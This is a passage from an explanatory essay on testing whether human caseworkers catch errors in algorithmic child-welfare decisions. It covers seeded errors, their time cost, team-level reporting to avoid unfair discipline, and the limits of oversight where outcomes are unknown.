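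Seeded errors are harder to game, but overseers may learn to recognise them or warn each other about them, and a manager who wants good results can choose easy ones. An outside auditor would prevent much of this by choosing the errors and changing them regularly. Regulators could supply the errors, as long as they understood the deployer's work well enough to make them realistic.

Testing also takes time away from real cases. At one seeded error in 50 cases, each caseworker spends about 10 minutes a day on it, which adds up to a fifth of one full-time job in a team of ten. Somebody must also prepare the test cases and audit a sample of real ones. This is a real burden for a small office, though a modest one compared with hiring extra staff, and without testing the office can't tell whether the extra staff are catching errors.

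Overseers have a more serious objection, which is that seeded errors are a form of surveillance and employers can use the results to punish people. Individual results are also unreliable. Suppose 100 caseworkers each catch 60% of errors on average, and each is tested on 10 seeded errors. By chance alone, about five of them will catch three or fewer and look incompetent. An employer that disciplined those five would be punishing them for bad luck and teaching the rest to reject anything suspicious. Reporting results by team avoids most of this unfairness and is enough to show whether working conditions are adequate. EDPS recommends that failures lead to a review of what went wrong in the system, "not scapegoating".

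Seeding errors can't test overseers' judgment where nobody knows the right answer. A caseworker who decides not to investigate a report of child maltreatment, for example, may never learn whether the child was safe. A deployer can still seed factual errors in such cases, such as another family's records in the file, and measure whether overseers notice. It can have two people judge the same case independently, although they may agree because they share a prejudice. Gaube and colleagues also describe a slower kind of oversight, in which someone studies the system's results over days or weeks for patterns that no single case would reveal, such as consistently higher scores for one group of families.

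None of these methods shows whether a particular family needed a visit. Under Green's proposal, an agency should leave such decisions to people unless it can show that an algorithm improves them. Nobody can show that people decide these cases well on their own either, but an agency that adds an algorithm would rely on an overseer to correct it and couldn't find out whether she does.
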